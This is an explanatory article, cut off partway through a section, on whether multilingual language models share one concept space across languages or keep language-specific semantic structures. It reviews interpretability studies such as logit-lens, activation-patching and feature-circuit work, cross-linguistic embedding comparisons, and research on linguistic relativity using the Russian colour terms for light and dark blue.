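# Do language models trained on many languages learn different semantic structures, and does it make them more capable?

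## What it means for a language model to have a semantic structure

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Most current models learn from many languages at once. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report 140 languages for Google's Gemini and 119 languages and dialects for Alibaba's Qwen3. Languages divide up the world in partly different ways. Russian, for example, has two everyday words where English has "blue", *goluboy* for lighter shades and *siniy* for darker ones. A model that learns from both could end up with one arrangement of colours for both languages, a separate one for each, or a compromise that fits neither well. Whether the arrangement makes the model more capable is a separate question.

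### From text to hidden states

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English words mostly stay whole, because English makes up so much of the training text. Words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin show that the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. The model then replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, its token embedding. This list is the same wherever the token occurs, and it might have 768 or 1,024 entries, or more in large models.

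The rest of the network changes these lists step by step. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which have a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer updates a token's list by adding a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, which is called attention, and the output of a small network that works on that token alone. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The word "it" always starts from the same embedding. But after the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because", an example from the transformer chapter of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), its hidden state draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", the two things it might refer to. "Blue" likewise gets different hidden states in "the sky was blue" and "she felt blue".

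The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

A language model can learn about meaning, even though nothing in the training procedure refers to it, because words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth described this regularity in the 1950s, and it is now known as the distributional hypothesis. For example, a reader who has never seen the word "ongchoi" but reads that it is sautéed with garlic and served over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts (Jurafsky and Martin,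 2025, embeddings chapter). A network that has to predict the words around "ongchoi" does best by treating it much like "spinach", so training tends to move the lists of numbers that represent the two words closer together.

The usual measure of how close two such lists are is cosine similarity. If each list is an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, the measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

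$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that counts how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a word. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine between "information" and "digital" is 0.996, and between "information" and "cherry" it is 0.018. The same formula applies to a language model's lists, whose numbers are learned instead of counted.

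*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) tested whether closeness in a model corresponds to closeness for people. It used 360 English words that 1,750 Americans had rated on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, Kozlowski and Boutyline found a direction in the hidden states of two Llama 3 models by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from a little over 0.3 to over 0.8. Pushing a word's hidden state along one direction, such as towards "beautiful", also changed the model's ratings of the word on other scales, and changed them more when the cosine between the two directions was larger. The angles therefore affect what the model outputs, though much less in the 70-billion-parameter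 model than in the one with 3 billion. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) applied the same kind of test to token embeddings, using 301 words and 28 scales, so the idea is not limited to hidden states. The raters in both studies were all Americans judging English words, so we can't tell from them whose associations a model would reproduce in Russian.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that single cosine values can be arbitrary, because training may determine the products between learned lists of numbers but not the scale of individual dimensions, and changing that scale changes the angles. A cosine of 0.7 therefore means little until it is compared with other cosines from the same model or with an outside standard such as human ratings.

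### Relations among concepts

A model's semantic structure is the pattern of relations among its concepts, including which are close together, which are far apart, and which are at opposite ends of a scale. This structure is distinct from the words that name the concepts. English speakers can name the colour of a summer sky, but they need two words, "light blue", to distinguish it from navy. *Modeling Color Terminology Across Thousands of Languages* (2019) explains that "light blue" therefore fails one of the usual tests for a *basic* colour term. Linguists usually count two basic terms for blue in Russian. Suppose a model produced the following cosine similarities, which are invented for illustration.

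| Pair of colours | In English text | In Russian text |
|---|---|---|
| light blue and dark blue | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| light blue and green | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| dark blue and green | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Both columns contain the same three colours, and all three can be translated between English and Russian. The semantic structures differ because the nearest neighbour of light blue is dark blue in English and green in Russian. If every Russian score were just 0.1 lower than its English counterpart, the structures would be the same. One way to measure the difference is to rank the pairs of colours from closest to farthest in each language and correlate the two rankings. The correlation is 1 for identical structures and 0.5 for these two columns.

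*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in six real models. It uses descriptions of colours in ten languages, including Russian, and measures how well the similarity tables of each pair of languages agree, with a maximum score of 1. Average agreement was between 0.56 and 0.71 at the token embeddings and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last layer. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, it fell to 0.13 halfway through the network and then rose to 0.47. The languages therefore share a good part of their colour structure, but far from all of it. Some of the agreement at the input may come from word pieces that several languages have in common. The averages also cover all colours and language pairs, so they do not show how the models represent the two Russian blues.

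This structure comes from text, and in the same study the models' similarities between colours only weakly matched a standard map of how colours look to the human eye. In English, the best match was three to four times higher for descriptions that contained a basic colour term ("bright red") than for those without one ("dull teal"), which hints that a language's basic colour words affect how a model arranges colours.

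### Comparing models that were trained separately

The hidden states at a given layer of one model all use the same coordinates, but separately trained models do not share coordinates. Training starts from random numbers, so the seventeenth entry of a list in one model need not correspond to the seventeenth entry in another. For example, one tiny model might represent light blue as (1, 0) and dark blue as (0.8, 0.6), while another uses (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the two blues is 0.8 in each model, so the structure is identical, and a quarter turn maps one model exactly onto the other. But the cosine between light blue in one model and light blue in the other is 0, even though both represent the same color. Real models' lists may also differ in length, so they can't be compared this way without preparation. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's study, the smaller Llama model has lists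 of 3,072 numbers and the larger one has lists of 8,192.

Hence the need for representation matching, which means mapping one set of representations onto another before comparing them. The classical method, orthogonal Procrustes, looks for the rotation (or reflection) that brings the two sets as close together as possible:

$$W^{\star}=\arg\min_{W^{\top}W=I}\ \lVert X_A W-X_B\rVert_F$$

Here each row of $X_A$ and $X_B$ holds the numbers for one word in model A and model B, and the expression to be minimised is the overall distance between the two tables. The condition $W^{\top}W=I$ restricts $W$ to rotations and reflections. These preserve every angle and distance within a model, so the matching cannot create or remove a difference in structure. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, also describes linear regression, a looser alternative that can stretch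 the space as well as turn it. Linear regression fits more closely, but it may remove the differences being studied. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a second family of methods, which skip the matching and compare the pattern of distances inside one model with the pattern inside the other, much as with the ranked colour pairs above.

Researchers should fit the rotation on one set of words and test it on another, because a good fit on the first set is weak evidence of a good fit on other words. They should also measure seed variation, which is the difference between models trained identically except for their random starting point. Such models never match perfectly, so a difference between models trained on different languages can count as an effect of language only if it is larger than the seed variation. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee,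 Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) took both precautions. It fitted the rotation on 3,000 common English words and tested it on 1,000 other concepts, treating token embeddings and hidden states separately.

### Three separate questions

One model may represent the same meaning differently depending on the language of the text. Loyola and colleagues tested this by giving a model Russian and English descriptions of the same colours and comparing the results. Some researchers favour a three-stage account, in which a model turns every language into common concepts in its middle layers and back into words at the end. Others take views inspired by linguistic relativity, the idea that a language shapes how its speakers think.

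A separate question is whether models trained on different mixtures represent the *same* language differently. For example, English "light blue" might lie farther from English "dark blue" in a model that has also learned Russian than in one that has learned only English. This could happen even if the bilingual model represents its two languages in exactly the same way, because their common structure may differ from the English-only one. Evidence for a shared concept space therefore does not show that adding a language left the representation of English unchanged. To test whether it does, Mukherjee and colleagues used 40 small models that learned either English only or English and one of eight other languages.

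Showing that either difference changes what a model can do requires separate evidence. Rotating all the hidden states at one layer and undoing the rotation at the next changes every number in between but leaves the output the same. Mukherjee and colleagues measured internal representations, and they state that their results do not show any change in output. A changed output is also not necessarily better. A model that keeps the two blues well apart might translate Russian paint catalogues more accurately without improving at arithmetic. Russian text may also raise a model's scores by teaching it facts that its English text lacked, without changing how its concepts are arranged.

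### Measuring capability

Researchers measure capability in two main ways. One is prediction loss, which they calculate on text the model has not trained on. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. The loss is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 1.11 if it is "the". The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction would have a loss of 0. (Perplexity, which many papers report instead, is the same quantity on another scale.) Loss is sensitive to small improvements, but it depends on how the text is split into tokens. When a language's words are split into many tokens, the difficulty of predicting them is spread over more predictions,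 so the losses per token in German and in English are not directly comparable.

The other measure is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 questions in 57 fields, including medicine, mathematics and law. Accuracy is closer to what most people mean by capability, but it can mislead when the training text contains the questions. Scores also depend on the language of the test. Training on more Russian text should improve Russian scores, but whether it also helps with mathematics or reasoning in general, including in English, is contested.

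### How much of each language a model learns from

A model trained on 119 or 140 languages may get most of its text from only a few of them. *MrBERT* (2026) gives token counts for a family of multilingual encoders, which are models that produce representations of text instead of continuing it. English supplies 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, or 67%. Spanish comes next with 8.6%, German has 2.9% and Russian 2.3%. Irish has 0.64 billion tokens, about one for every 6,500 in English.

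Text-generating models can be trained on an even higher proportion of English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) deliberately raised the share of German, but it was still only 7.2% of the main pretraining phase. The original recipe, from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, used 5% multilingual text in total. A small share can still be a large amount of text. The 7.2% is about 1.65 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text, which is more than nine times the German in the MrBERT mixture. Both the share and the amount can influence what a model learns, and studies that vary one often vary the other.

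The imbalance between languages in training data affects how well experimental results apply to the models people use. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each of their bilingual models for half its steps on English and half on the other language. A mixture like MrBERT's has one Russian token for every 29 English tokens. If a model trained on such a mixture lacked the Russian distinction between light and dark blue, the reason might simply be that the training data contained too little Russian.

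## The view that models learn one set of concepts for all languages

On this view, a multilingual model has a single set of concepts and attaches the words of each language to it. It could learn what a mill is mostly from English text, and would then need Russian text only to learn that the word for it is *melnitsa*. Such a model wouldn't have to learn everything twice, so it could be good at Russian even if little of its training text is Russian. The concepts would sit in a shared concept space, which is a region of hidden states, usually in the middle layers, where the model represents the same meaning in nearly the same way whatever the language.

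### Reasons to expect convergence

The simplest reason to expect shared concepts is that all languages describe the same world. Mills grind grain in both Estonia and France, so a network predicting the words around Estonian *veski* has to learn much the same patterns as one predicting the words around French *moulin*. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*. They used three BERT models, an older kind of encoder, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. Using about 1,650 matching sentences from *The Little Prince*, they fitted a rotation between two models on half of the sentences and correlated the models' hidden states on the other half. Measured against untrained networks, the correlation was 0.05 at the first layer, 0.15 in the later middle layers and 0.12 at the last.

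The three models shared no parameters and were trained on no translations, so neither can explain their agreement, which is evidence for the argument from a common world. But the agreement is weak, since a correlation of 0.15 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The test text, a professionally translated children's book, also made agreement more likely, because the translators set out to keep the meaning the same.

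The study also used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to the book in their native language. A mapping from the English model's hidden states to the brain activity of English listeners predicted the activity of French and Chinese listeners at the same sentences almost as well. The gap was clearest in areas that process speech sounds. This suggests that most of what an English model shares with an English listener isn't specific to English. But all the listeners were following the same plot, so anything in a model that tracks the plot would help predict brain activity across languages, even if it were much coarser than the arrangement of individual concepts.

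In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this argument, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, because all of these data come from one underlying reality. English and Russian texts would then be two views of that reality. A model whose representations had converged on it would distinguish the two Russian blues in every language, because both shades exist whether or not a language has separate words for them.

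Sharing concepts across languages also frees capacity within a single model. A network has a fixed number of parameters, and if it stores the concept of a mill only once, it can use the rest for something else. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect on translation. If every concept has its own version in each language, a model needs a separate procedure for each pair of input and output languages, which makes 110 for 11 languages. With shared concepts, it needs one per output language, or 11.

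### From words to concepts and back

In the three-stage account, a model's first layers turn the input text into concepts, the middle layers process those concepts, and the last layers express the result in the output language.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave this account its best-known early support. They studied Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which treats an earlier layer's hidden states as if they were the last layer's and computes next-token probabilities from them.

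One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives *fleur* ("flower") for the model to translate. On tasks of this kind, the probabilities in the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word had the highest probability, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word had the highest probability. The pattern was similar in the two smaller models, and when the task was to fill a gap in a sentence.

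Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 works with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to the words of other languages. They rejected the idea that the model translates into English and back, because most of a middle-layer hidden state points in directions that have little effect on the choice of the next word, and the logit lens does not detect that part.

The logit lens only allows observation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic combined observation with intervention to study the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its hidden states into features, which are directions that each stand for one property, and traced which features activate which others. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active. These activated features for largeness,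 and language-specific features then determined the word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of this circuit, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three traced circuits.

The researchers then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in French and in Chinese, so these features cause the answer. But to make the model produce synonyms instead of opposites, the researchers had to set the new features to six times their natural strength.

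To test how general the sharing is, Anthropic compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and high in between, as expected under the three-stage account. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. This is some evidence against the idea that models share concepts mainly to save capacity, because a larger model has more room for separate ones. The Platonic hypothesis fits better, but the smaller model may simply have been worse at Chinese. Overlap also shows only that a feature responds to several languages, and a separate test is needed to tell whether it has the same function in each.

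### Moving a concept from one translation to another

Activation patching tests the view by replacing part of a model's hidden state with the corresponding part from another input. Dumas and colleagues used it to test whether a hidden state represents the concept and the language separately, or entangles them so that the model has a "German lemon" and a "Russian lemon" but no general concept of a lemon. Averaging the hidden states for "lemon" over several languages should preserve the concept if the two are separate and distort it if they are entangled.

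Researchers averaged a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's internal representations of a concept over five language pairs and inserted the result into a translation from French to Chinese. This made the correct Chinese word more probable. Averaging over different prompts for a single language pair had no such effect, so the improvement did not come just from averaging out differences in prompt wording. The same results held in several other models, including Aya 23, which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

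Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, extended the method to follow a model through its training. Their illustration turns a skirt into a mill:

1. The model receives five Spanish words with their English translations, and then *molino* ("mill") to translate. The researchers record the hidden states at the last token of *molino*, from a middle layer up to the last.
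2. They do the same for other language pairs, such as Polish to Russian, and average the recorded states layer by layer.
3. The model receives a different task, which is to translate *seelik*, the Estonian word for "skirt", into French. Without interference, the right answer would be *jupe*.
4. At the last token of *seelik*, the researchers overwrite the model's hidden states with the averages for "mill".

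The model now writes *moulin*, the French word for "mill". The averages included no French or Estonian, so they must contain the concept in a form that the model can express in a language they didn't include. The model also still follows the instruction to answer in French after the concept is replaced, as expected if the instruction and the concept are separate.

Körner and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints, or saved versions, of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model for mainly European languages. They used 256 pairs of concepts, all nouns, and 11 languages. English made up half of the training text for most of the run, French and Spanish about 6%, and Estonian and Finnish about 1%. Three of the languages (Welsh, Swahili and Cantonese) were not in the training data. The researchers scored answers in English, Russian and Mandarin, and counted a translation as correct only if the whole word was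 right. Earlier studies had mostly checked the probability of the first token, which does not distinguish "organ" from "organizer".

The shared space appeared early. For most language pairs, the patched model produced the intended word about as often as the same checkpoint did in ordinary translation, or more often. This held throughout training, starting with the first checkpoint at about 48 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the total. To check whether the model first learned separate concepts for each language and merged them later, with English in the lead, Körner and colleagues also patched in hidden states from an English-only task. At first, these worked better than averages that left English out when the answer was to be in English, but for answers in Russian and Mandarin they did no better, and sometimes worse.

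How well a language connects to the shared space depends on how much text in that language the model has seen. Patching improved translation into English most, Mandarin less and Russian least, which is also the order of their shares in the training text. In the last tenth of training, the developers added translated texts that pair several languages with one another instead of only with English, and translation improved for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. They raised the share of high-quality text at the same time, so the translated texts may not account for all of the improvement. Körner and colleagues also tested two larger models. In OLMo-2 7B, which learned from English text with a little of other languages mixed in by accident, patching from other languages worked less well than in the multilingual EuroLLM and Apertus 8B. Some sharing seems to develop with very little multilingual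 text, and training on more of it increases the sharing.

Native speakers then checked the patched answers and found that some of the apparent gains were not better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model wrote "avocado", and the patched one wrote "attorney", which matched the answer key. For Spanish *mañana*, patching changed "morning" to "tomorrow". It also stopped the model from copying French *tour* into English as "tour" when the answer was "tower". In each case, patching changed which meaning or spelling the model chose. The improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may have come partly from the same effect, so it is weaker evidence of a cleaner concept than it seems. Averaging still did no damage, which supports a shared space.

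### What averaging removes

Averaging solves the problem of *avocat* because other languages in the set have separate words for the lawyer and the fruit. For Russian *goluboy*, the same operation would remove the very thing that makes the word interesting. Suppose that the hidden state for concept $c$ in language $\ell$ has three parts:

$$h_{c,\ell}=m_c+s_\ell+r_{c,\ell}$$

Here $m_c$ is what the concept has in common across languages, $s_\ell$ is the same for every word of the language, and $r_{c,\ell}$ is specific to this concept in this language. Averaging over several languages keeps all of $m_c$ but dilutes each $r_{c,\ell}$. For translation from French to English, for example, Körner and colleagues averaged over 42 language pairs formed from seven languages. Anything peculiar to the Russian source word had a weight of one seventh in the average, so a model could have rich structure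 specific to Russian and still pass the test.

The choice of concepts biases the results in the same direction, because each concept needs a translation in every language. Dumas and colleagues note that they left out words like German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. Patching can show that $m_c$ exists and that the model uses it, but it provides little information about the size of $r_{c,\ell}$.

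In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) measured all three parts in a version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The study covered 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages. Mathewson divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. A ratio of about 1 means that translations of "water" are no closer to one another than to words for other things. For words on their own, the ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 obtained with shuffled labels.

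Mathewson then subtracted each language's average from all of its words. In an invented example, English "water" is (1, 0) and "fire" is (0, 1), while the Finnish words are (4, 3) and (3, 4). The two words for water start far apart, but subtracting the averages, (0.5, 0.5) for English and (3.5, 3.5) for Finnish, gives (0.5, −0.5) for water and (−0.5, 0.5) for fire in both languages. In the real model, the subtraction raised the ratio to 2.46, so concepts became about twice as distinct. Among languages with different scripts, the ratio reached 2.60, so similar spelling can't be the explanation.

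The study repeated the measurement with each word placed in an English sentence, "I saw a … near the river."

| | Word alone | Word in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of concepts before subtraction | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Separation of concepts after subtraction | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| Variation due to the concept ($m_c$) | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Variation due to the language ($s_\ell$) | 25.7% | 3.8% |
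| Variation due to the combination ($r_{c,\ell}$) | 29.6% | 31.8% |

The doubling therefore holds for words on their own. Words from different languages were already closer together when placed in the English sentence, and subtraction added only about a fifth.

The last row of the table matters more than the ratio for the question of semantic structure. Subtracting a language's average moves all of its words by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. If concepts are arranged differently in two languages, the difference remains in $r_{c,\ell}$. With the language part removed, this component makes up about 40% of the variation for single words and a third for words in the sentence. Some of that is surely noise, for example from rare words and English labels with two meanings, such as "bark", but some of it is systematic. When the word for "man" in a language deviated from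 its common position, the word for "woman" tended to deviate in the same direction, while Mathewson found no such link between unrelated concepts. Real differences in structure would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because related words in many languages are built from the same pieces.

So NLLB-200 represents much of what it learns in a way that is common to all its languages, but a sizeable part is not shared. A large common core is to be expected in this model, because its developers trained it to translate, and a common representation helps directly with that. Training a model only to predict the next token puts less pressure on it to form one. The study's colour test also did not check whether the model distinguishes the Russian blues, because it used the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's list of 11 basic colour terms, which has a single blue.

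### A neutral space or an English one

Some researchers accept that models have a common space but think it is really an English one. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for this in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, using longer, open-ended texts. They applied the logit lens to four models writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. As Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, English words for the water, the lake and the sun appeared in the middle layers before the model produced the French nouns. Small grammatical words such as *du* did not appear in English first.

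Schut and colleagues counted how many words had their English equivalent appear inside the model before the model produced the word itself. In Mandarin, where no shared spellings with English inflate the count, the figure was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41% for Aya 23 35B. Gemma is the least multilingual of the four, and Aya, with 23 languages, is the most. Models trained on a more varied mix of languages thus seem to go through English less often, although these four also differ in size and design.

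Schut and colleagues' other main test was steering, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden states to push its output towards a topic, such as animals. They computed directions from sentences in five languages. The English directions generally worked best, even when the output was meant to be in one of the other four languages. They reason that if the space were neutral between languages, directions from all five would have worked equally well.

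That inference is open to doubt. A model that has read far more English may represent English sentences more precisely, so directions computed from them would be more accurate even in a space that favoured no language. The English-only patches in EuroLLM also had no advantage for Russian and Mandarin answers, which is hard to explain if the model's concepts are English ones. Some of the evidence from Schut and colleagues supports shared concepts. When they blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in two languages, the model still tended to answer correctly, though it was more likely to answer in English.

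The logit lens results also don't show that the concepts in the middle layers are arranged as English arranges them. If the same small vector favouring English words were added to every hidden state in those layers, the logit lens would give English words everywhere, but the distances between concepts wouldn't change. The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like this case. According to Anthropic, the multilingual features have stronger direct connections to English output words than to others, which makes English the default for output without making the features themselves English.

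Changing the training mixture is one way to separate the two readings. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models with different shares of English. Shared representations formed even when the mixture contained no English and no other language dominated, so a common space does not require English. English might still skew the space towards its own distinctions when it supplies most of the text.

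Testing for that requires concepts that English and another language divide differently, such as Russian *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). The two should stay clearly apart in the middle layers if the space is neutral, but if it is English-shaped, they should move close together there, as two shades of "blue", and separate again only near the output. The comparison would need models trained on equal amounts of Russian text, some with English and some without. The matched bilingual models of Mukherjee and colleagues come close to this design, but they were all trained on English.

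## The view that each language carries its own structure of meaning

On this view, two words can be correct translations of each other and still have different neighbours. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, give the example of English *beautiful* and French *beau*. In English text, the words closest to *beautiful* include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. The French words for these three are much less similar to *beau*, at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. A model that treated French as a set of new names for English concepts would get such relations wrong. People who hold this view can accept that languages have a large common core, but they expect the part of a representation that is specific to one concept in one language to follow patterns that a model could learn.

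### Linguistic relativity

The idea comes from linguistic relativity, also known as the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. Whorf did fieldwork on Hopi, a language of Arizona, and concluded that it does not mark tense the way European languages do and that its speakers therefore perceive time differently. A later analysis found that Hopi does have tenses, one for the future and one for everything else. The strong form of the hypothesis is that a language determines what its speakers can think or perceive, while the weak form is that it only influences thought, for example by making some distinctions easier to notice or remember.

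The strong form has little support today. Kann (2019) writes in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* that research has disproved it, because human biology constrains how people perceive and name colours whatever their language. The weak form has revived, but people disagree about how important it is. A book announcement on LINGUIST List (2025) calls the claim that linguistic structure affects thought a "trivial truism".

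Much of the evidence for the weak form comes from studies of colour. In a typical experiment, people see a colour briefly and then pick it out from a pair. English speakers do this better when one colour is green and the other blue than when both are green or both are blue. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with different colour categories, do better when the pair crosses a colour boundary in their own language, but not when it crosses an English one. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that such results are banal, because people may simply remember a colour both as an image and as a word, which works better than one memory alone.

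*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) reports a test that needs almost no memory. Participants saw three blue squares at once and had to say which of the bottom two matched the top one. When the two shades were close, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds if one was *goluboy* (light blue) and the other *siniy* (dark blue), and 1,288 if both had the same name. This 124-millisecond advantage disappeared when they silently rehearsed a string of digits, but not when they remembered a spatial pattern. English speakers had no such advantage in any condition. The results suggest that Russian speakers were using the words as they looked, and that the words had not permanently changed how they see.

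A later study casts doubt on this well-known result. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task with 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of the original four. They found no advantage at the boundary between the two blues among 17 Russian speakers in Scotland or in a second group in Moscow, though the Moscow group did show an advantage at the boundary between light blue and green. They suspect that the original effect came from the darkest pairs, which are hard to tell apart and slowed the average response for shades with the same name. However, their study was not identical to the original, because their screen could reproduce only 15 of the 20 blues and most of the Russian speakers in Scotland had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states. The Russian speakers in Scotland also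 switched from one name to the other more abruptly than the control group switched from "dark blue" to "light blue", so their categories were sharper even though their reactions were no faster.

A language model learns about the colours from how people write about them. It can learn to separate blues as Russian does if Russian writers use *goluboy* and *siniy* in different contexts, which they could do even if they saw the colours exactly as English writers do.

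### Comparing languages through their texts

Researchers usually use word embeddings to compare languages at this scale. These are fixed lists of numbers, like a language model's token embeddings, but each represents a whole word. A small network learns each word's embedding from the words that tend to occur near it.

Thompson and colleagues used embeddings from the Wikipedias of 41 languages to compare 1,010 everyday meanings. To compare a word such as *beautiful* in two languages, they took its nearest neighbours in one, looked up their translations in the other, and correlated the word's similarities to those neighbours across the two languages. They repeated this in the opposite direction and averaged the results. A score of 1 means that the word relates to its neighbours in the same way in both languages, and a score of 0 means that the two sets of similarities are unrelated.

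Numbers, words for time and words for close relatives scored highest, between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. Concreteness made no significant difference, although Thompson and colleagues had reasoned that concrete words should agree best if words just label divisions that everyone perceives. The words that agreed best belong to tightly organised systems. "Daughter", "son" and "aunt" differ in a few respects, such as sex and generation, and five and ten are related in much the same way in any language that counts in tens.

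Even two collections of English text give different embeddings, and when Thompson and colleagues compared English with English in this way, the average score was only 0.53. Compared with that, 0.37 for "dog" is fairly high, while 0.12 for "feather" is still low. Pairs of languages also agreed more when their speakers' societies shared more of 92 non-linguistic cultural traits, even after controlling for geography and the history of the languages. Random errors in the embeddings alone would not produce this pattern.

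*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) examined the whole vocabulary, not just near neighbours. It sampled 10,000 words, compared the distances between them in the Wikipedias of 35 languages, and grouped them by position into clusters such as astronomy ("earth", "sun") and religion ("sacred", "deity"). Distances within clusters correlated better across languages than distances between clusters, by an average of 0.038. So speakers of two languages may group the same things together but differ in whether, say, family is close to food or to tragedy. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such links between distant domains give rise to metaphors and analogies.

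Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones, which Thompson and colleagues had not found. When Lewis and colleagues divided the words into ten groups by concreteness, concreteness and agreement across languages had a correlation of 0.82 over the groups. They attribute the different result to method. The earlier study drew its words from 21 chosen domains and compared each word with only its 100 nearest neighbours, which leaves out the relations between words far apart in meaning, and these vary most.

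A second set of texts involves no translation. It contains 38,500 essays written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test, by learners with 35 different native languages. They all wrote in English on the same topics, but essays by people with the same native language resembled one another more than they resembled other essays. This effect was weaker among better writers. The pattern of similar clusters with different relations between them appeared here too, with a gap of 0.058. Lewis and colleagues call this a "semantic accent". If they are right, the English text used to train language models contains traces of other languages, because many of its writers learned English as a second language.

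In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (2026), Fu, Chu and colleagues at Beijing Normal University and Peking University showed how much the measured agreement between languages depends on the points of comparison. Using embeddings for 53 languages, they described each concept by its distances to a set of anchor words, then correlated these descriptions between languages. A rose, for example, might be near the words for red and far from those for loud. Converted to ordinary correlations, average agreement was about 0.32 when the anchors were a word's 100 nearest neighbours and 0.40 when they were the entire word list. It rose to 0.56 when the anchors stood for 13 dimensions taken from brain research, such as colour, taste, sound, number and emotion. Only about one in 200 randomly assembled sets of 13 dimensions produced agreement that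 high.

Languages can thus look similar or quite different in the same embeddings, depending on what is compared. They largely share a structure along broad sensory and social dimensions. Differences along those dimensions correlated with climate, even after Fu and colleagues controlled for geography, culture and the relatedness of the languages, and ratings by 253 speakers of eight languages were consistent with this. This is only a correlation, but part of what differs between languages may come from where people live. If so, English text written in the same climates might teach a model some of the same things.

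### 196 concepts in 81 languages

The studies discussed so far trained separate embeddings for each language. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) instead uses representations from two encoders, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R-large, each trained on many languages together. It takes its concepts from the Swadesh lists of basic vocabulary, which linguists use to compare languages.

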